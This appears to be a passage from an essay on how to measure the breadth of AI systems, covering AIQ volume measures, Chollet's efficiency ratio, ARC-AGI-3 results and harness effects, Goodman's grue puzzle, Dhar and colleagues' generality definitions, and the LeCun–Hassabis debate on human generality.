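Suppose a network scores 90% on either test alone but only 70% on an even mixture, and the gap shrinks linearly to zero as the mixture approaches either test alone. The gap forms a triangle with base 1 and height 0.2, so its area is D = 0.1.

The distance of each test's point from the origin is multiplied by the system's performance on that test, which is between 0 and 1. The system's AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points. If the four original domains lie at right angles to each other, each at distance 1 from the origin, the volume is the product of the four performances divided by 24. The product is 1 × 0.2³ = 0.008 for system A and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for system B, so B's AIQ is 3.2 times as high. If the four kinds of chess ending lay at the same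 point, splitting them would change neither volume.

The protection disappears when the kinds of ending differ even slightly. Seven points that lie in seven different directions form a seven-dimensional shape. For a given set of points, its volume is proportional to the product of all seven performances, which is 0.008 for A and 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016, for B. A's volume is now almost five times B's, whether the endings are very different or nearly identical. The evaluator can avoid this by ignoring small differences, but then has to decide which differences count as small.

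The distances also depend on which networks the evaluator uses to measure them. A small network may have to give up some skill at one game to learn another, while a larger one has room for both. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge this and say that finding a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of systems is an open problem. So far they have applied the method to six simple tests, four on classifying images and two on balancing a pole on a cart.

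The method is still less arbitrary than drawing up a list of domains by hand. An evaluator can publish the networks and the procedure before testing A and B, and a critic can repeat the measurements. But the evaluator chooses which tests to place in the space, and the method cannot reveal an ability that none of those tests requires.

### Systems that learn new tasks

Suppose two systems can do the same thousand tasks. One is a collection of a thousand separate programs. The other can also work out a new task after a few attempts. Any count based on the thousand tasks gives them equal breadth, but they differ in a way that matters, and would differ even if nobody tested them. This is the main reason to think breadth is a property of the system.

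Strong performance in a fixed setting can hide a system's inability to adapt. Pereyda and Holder give the example of OpenAI Five, which was superhuman at the video game Dota under controlled conditions. Once the wider community could play against it, people found simple tricks that it couldn't adjust to, though a human opponent would have.

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019 that a high level of skill says little about intelligence, because developers can obtain it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, for a single task,

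efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The full definition averages this quantity over a range of tasks and over different courses of training.

For example, two systems reach the same skill at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5,000. If each system's built-in knowledge is equivalent to another 50 hands of practice and the game's difficulty is d, their efficiencies are d/100 and d/5,050. The quicker learner is about 50 times as efficient, although a test of their final skill would show no difference.

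Wang and Ji (2025) argue in *AGI as Second Being* that breadth grows out of depth. By depth they mean the ability to create new concepts, reconcile them through reasons and keep a consistent identity over time, rather than difficulty. They regard even very wide coverage of tasks as imitation if a system lacks these abilities. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it can't be used to rank two systems unless someone first turns the three abilities into tests.

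### Results on ARC-AGI

Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI series of tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic concepts such as objects and counting.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A system receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game. The official rankings use games that developers haven't seen, so that systems can't memorise them.

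The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means the system completed every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March and 7.78% in July.

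In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

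Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results from December for three more models. The table gives all four.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been similar. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Entrants had to run their systems on limited hardware and without internet access. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

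These results show that current systems can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but they don't measure the whole of Chollet's ratio. The score counts only actions within the game, so it leaves out a person's decades of prior experience and a language model's training on an enormous amount of text and, often, on other games and puzzles. It is unclear how to compare the two. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training had covered the relevant knowledge, so that training could contaminate even a test made of new puzzles.

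### The choice of new tasks

Evaluators have to choose the tasks on which they measure transfer, so the result still depends on the choice of test. The ARC-AGI-3 games all take place on a grid, proceed in turns and give clear feedback. A system that learns them in a few dozen moves may still be slow to learn a craft, a language with little written material or the unwritten rules of an office. Hong reports that the leading models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, which illustrates that a system can be strong on one range of tasks and weak on another.

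A fairly narrow system can also do well on a test of transfer. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score of 2025, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The result is evidence that the model can learn new grid puzzles, but nobody would expect it to write a letter or fix a program.

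The no-free-lunch theorems apply to learning as well as to skill. A system learns some games quickly because its learning method is biased toward the kinds of regularity they contain, and the same bias would slow it down in games that don't fit it. Chollet accepts this, and his definition of intelligence measures learning efficiency relative to a stated scope of tasks.

The two systems with a thousand tasks each still differ, whatever the test, because one can learn and the other can't. But the test determines how far that learning appears to reach, since a system can learn some kinds of task quickly and others slowly. A claim about transfer therefore needs to specify which tasks it covers, just as a claim about skill does.

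### Goodman's emeralds

The remaining view is that breadth relates a system to a declared range of tasks, as solubility relates a substance to a liquid. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so no one can say whether it is soluble without naming the liquid. Once the liquid is named, the answer depends on the sugar and the liquid, not on anyone's opinion.

Reynolds supports a view of this kind with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before that date, so finding more green ones before then can't decide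 between them.

Benchmark results raise the same problem with less peculiar hypotheses. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning may be able to do intellectual tasks in general, or it may be able to do only short, self-contained tasks in familiar formats, whatever the subject. Both hypotheses predict success on all four tests and on a hundred more of the same type.

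Bayes' rule shows how little the extra tests contribute. If G is the general hypothesis and N the narrower one, each result r changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(r | G) / P(r | N).

If a pass is equally likely under G and N, the likelihood ratio is 1, and odds that start at 1 to 1 stay there whether the model passes in four domains or four hundred. Suppose instead that the evaluator sets a task that lasts several days and requires the model to question a client. If success is 90% likely under G and 10% likely under N, a single pass moves the odds to 9 to 1.

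Testing a model in more domains can rule out some hypotheses, such as that it is good only at law, but not hypotheses about features that all the domains share. Reynolds therefore argues that a claim of generality needs evidence for the rule the evaluator uses to extend the result, and that more domains can't replace that evidence. Evaluators can get it by varying the features they suspect the result depends on, or by directly sampling the tasks they care about.

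Claims can also become broader step by step. Suppose one study shows that a benchmark predicts how well models do on a certain kind of office task, and another shows that success on this task predicts useful results in several companies. The two findings can be combined if both studies cover the same systems, tasks and conditions. Reynolds points out that these often differ, even when both studies are sound and use the same words. Makers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented answers because of how they had built them. An independent evaluation by Magesh and colleagues later found that the tools invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

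One worry about the relational view is that it lets developers pick a flattering range. A company could test its model on many tasks, define the range as the tasks on which it did well, and announce complete breadth. The remedy is to set the range before the test, or to let the people who will use the system set it. Readers could then at least see when a range was flattering, which they can't do when a system is only described as "general".

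### Expected performance over a range

Dhar and colleagues appear to disagree, because they want to base evaluation on generality itself. They separate it from two other assumptions, that some fixed set of tasks will always represent a system's ability and that "intelligence" is a real trait behind its performance. In their view, evaluators need neither. Their first definition of generality is

E(M) = the average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

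where f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t and Q is a probability distribution over tasks.

They illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The first engineer's robot can play polo because polo was in Q. Neither robot is guaranteed to be able to play cricket, which was not in Q. Generality in this sense is relative to Q, so the definition fits the relational view better than it first seems to.

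Dhar and colleagues also argue mathematically that testing on more tasks gives stronger guarantees about performance on new ones. Their argument assumes that the evaluator draws the test tasks independently from the distribution Q and that the new tasks also come from Q. Benchmark makers rarely choose tasks this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the tasks users bring next.

The size of the guarantee is also too optimistic. Their derivation first gives an error bound with two parts, one that shrinks as the number m of items per task grows and one that shrinks as the number n of tasks grows. The final formula has a single part that shrinks with the product nm, as if more items could make up for too few tasks. For a plain average over n tasks with m items each, the standard error is

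SE = √(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)),

where σ_b is how much the model's true success rate varies between tasks and σ_w is the variation between items within a task. Take σ_b = 20 points and σ_w = 50 points. With 4 tasks of 10,000 items each, the standard error is about 10 points. With 400 tasks of 100 items each, it is about 1 point, although the total number of items is the same. The number of tasks matters far more than the number of items, which supports the general advice of Dhar and colleagues to test widely.

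Their other definition of generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of a system's successes over levels of difficulty. Here S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, where ψ(h) is the same success curve as before and h̄ is the average difficulty of the solved items. A system that solves all five levels has a spread of 3.2 and one that solves only level 1 has a spread of 0.29, so the system that can do almost nothing comes out about eleven times as general as the one that can do everything. The original metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rates both as fully general.

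Splitting the chess domain raises system A's spread from 1.73 to 1.98 even under the original metric, a counterexample to Dhar and colleagues' claim that organising tasks by difficulty makes the comparison stable when the mixture of tasks changes. The share of items solved at each difficulty level is an average over tasks, so it depends on which tasks the evaluator included.

### What counts as one system

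If breadth is a relation between a system and a range of tasks, measuring it requires defining both. The name "AlphaZero" covers one learning algorithm and a separate network for each game, so it could refer to any of three systems.

| What counts as the system | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The chess network with its search | play chess |
| All three networks and a rule for choosing between them | play chess, Go and shogi |
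| The learning algorithm | learn a suitable game from its rules, given enough computation |

The second row describes a broader system than the first, but no part of it learned more than one game. A developer could extend it to a thousand games by adding networks, and it would then resemble the collection of a thousand programs. The third row describes something that transfers to new games, but it starts each one with no skill and needs long training. An evaluator who compares it with a person should say whether the person also gets time to train.

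The same question arises for language models, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. ARC Prize recorded scores for GPT-6 Astra ranging from 38.6%, with the standard harness and a medium amount of reasoning, to 99.9% with the provider adapter. The model's weights were the same throughout. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings keep the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

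Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model. Opus played first, Fable replayed every game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the better result counted. The score therefore depends on the harness and the replay rule as well as the two models.

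The harness only partly explains GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, though Constantin (2026) attributes the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Keeping earlier reasoning doesn't take every model close to 100%, since even tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.33% on the public games would give only 40%. The adapter let GPT-6 Astra use an ability that the standard harness had partly blocked.

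It is often impossible to attribute such a result to one component. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files, which it can consult after its working memory fills up. One version switches to a different set of weights after six hours. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices of design and training.

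Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who buys a finished product can treat everything inside it as one system. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method produces transfer has to hold the harness fixed, or the comparison will mix the effects of the training method with those of the harness.

### Whether people are general

Many definitions of AGI use human intelligence as the standard of generality. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people are highly specialised. He said people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Computers also easily beat people at tasks such as chess.

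Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, modern science and technology.

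LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary, but he also used a counting argument to show that people can learn only a vanishingly small share of all possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them all into two classes. A brain whose connections store about 3 × 10^15 bits can be in at most 2^(3 × 10^15) states, so it can sort the signals in at most that many ways. This is a tiny fraction of the total, because the exponent 3 × 10^15 has 16 digits, while the exponent 2^1,000,000 has about 300,000.

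The calculation is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Almost all of the tasks it counts are random lists of signals with no pattern, like the labellings in the no-free-lunch example. The calculation rules out universality, but it doesn't show that people are narrow across tasks that have some pattern or use.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite weakness, because it counts too many systems as general. A cheap programmable computer can also carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, yet without training it can do nothing useful by itself. People never have unlimited time or memory either. Someone with paper, books and years to study can learn far more than someone who has to answer at once, so the breadth of human intelligence also depends on what counts as the system.

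In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), LeCun and three co-authors develop the case for specialisation. They argue that human ability is a poor definition of generality and that developers should aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at any important task and fill gaps where people have no ability. This would change the declared range from tasks people can do to tasks worth doing, but someone would still have to declare it, since people disagree about which tasks are important.
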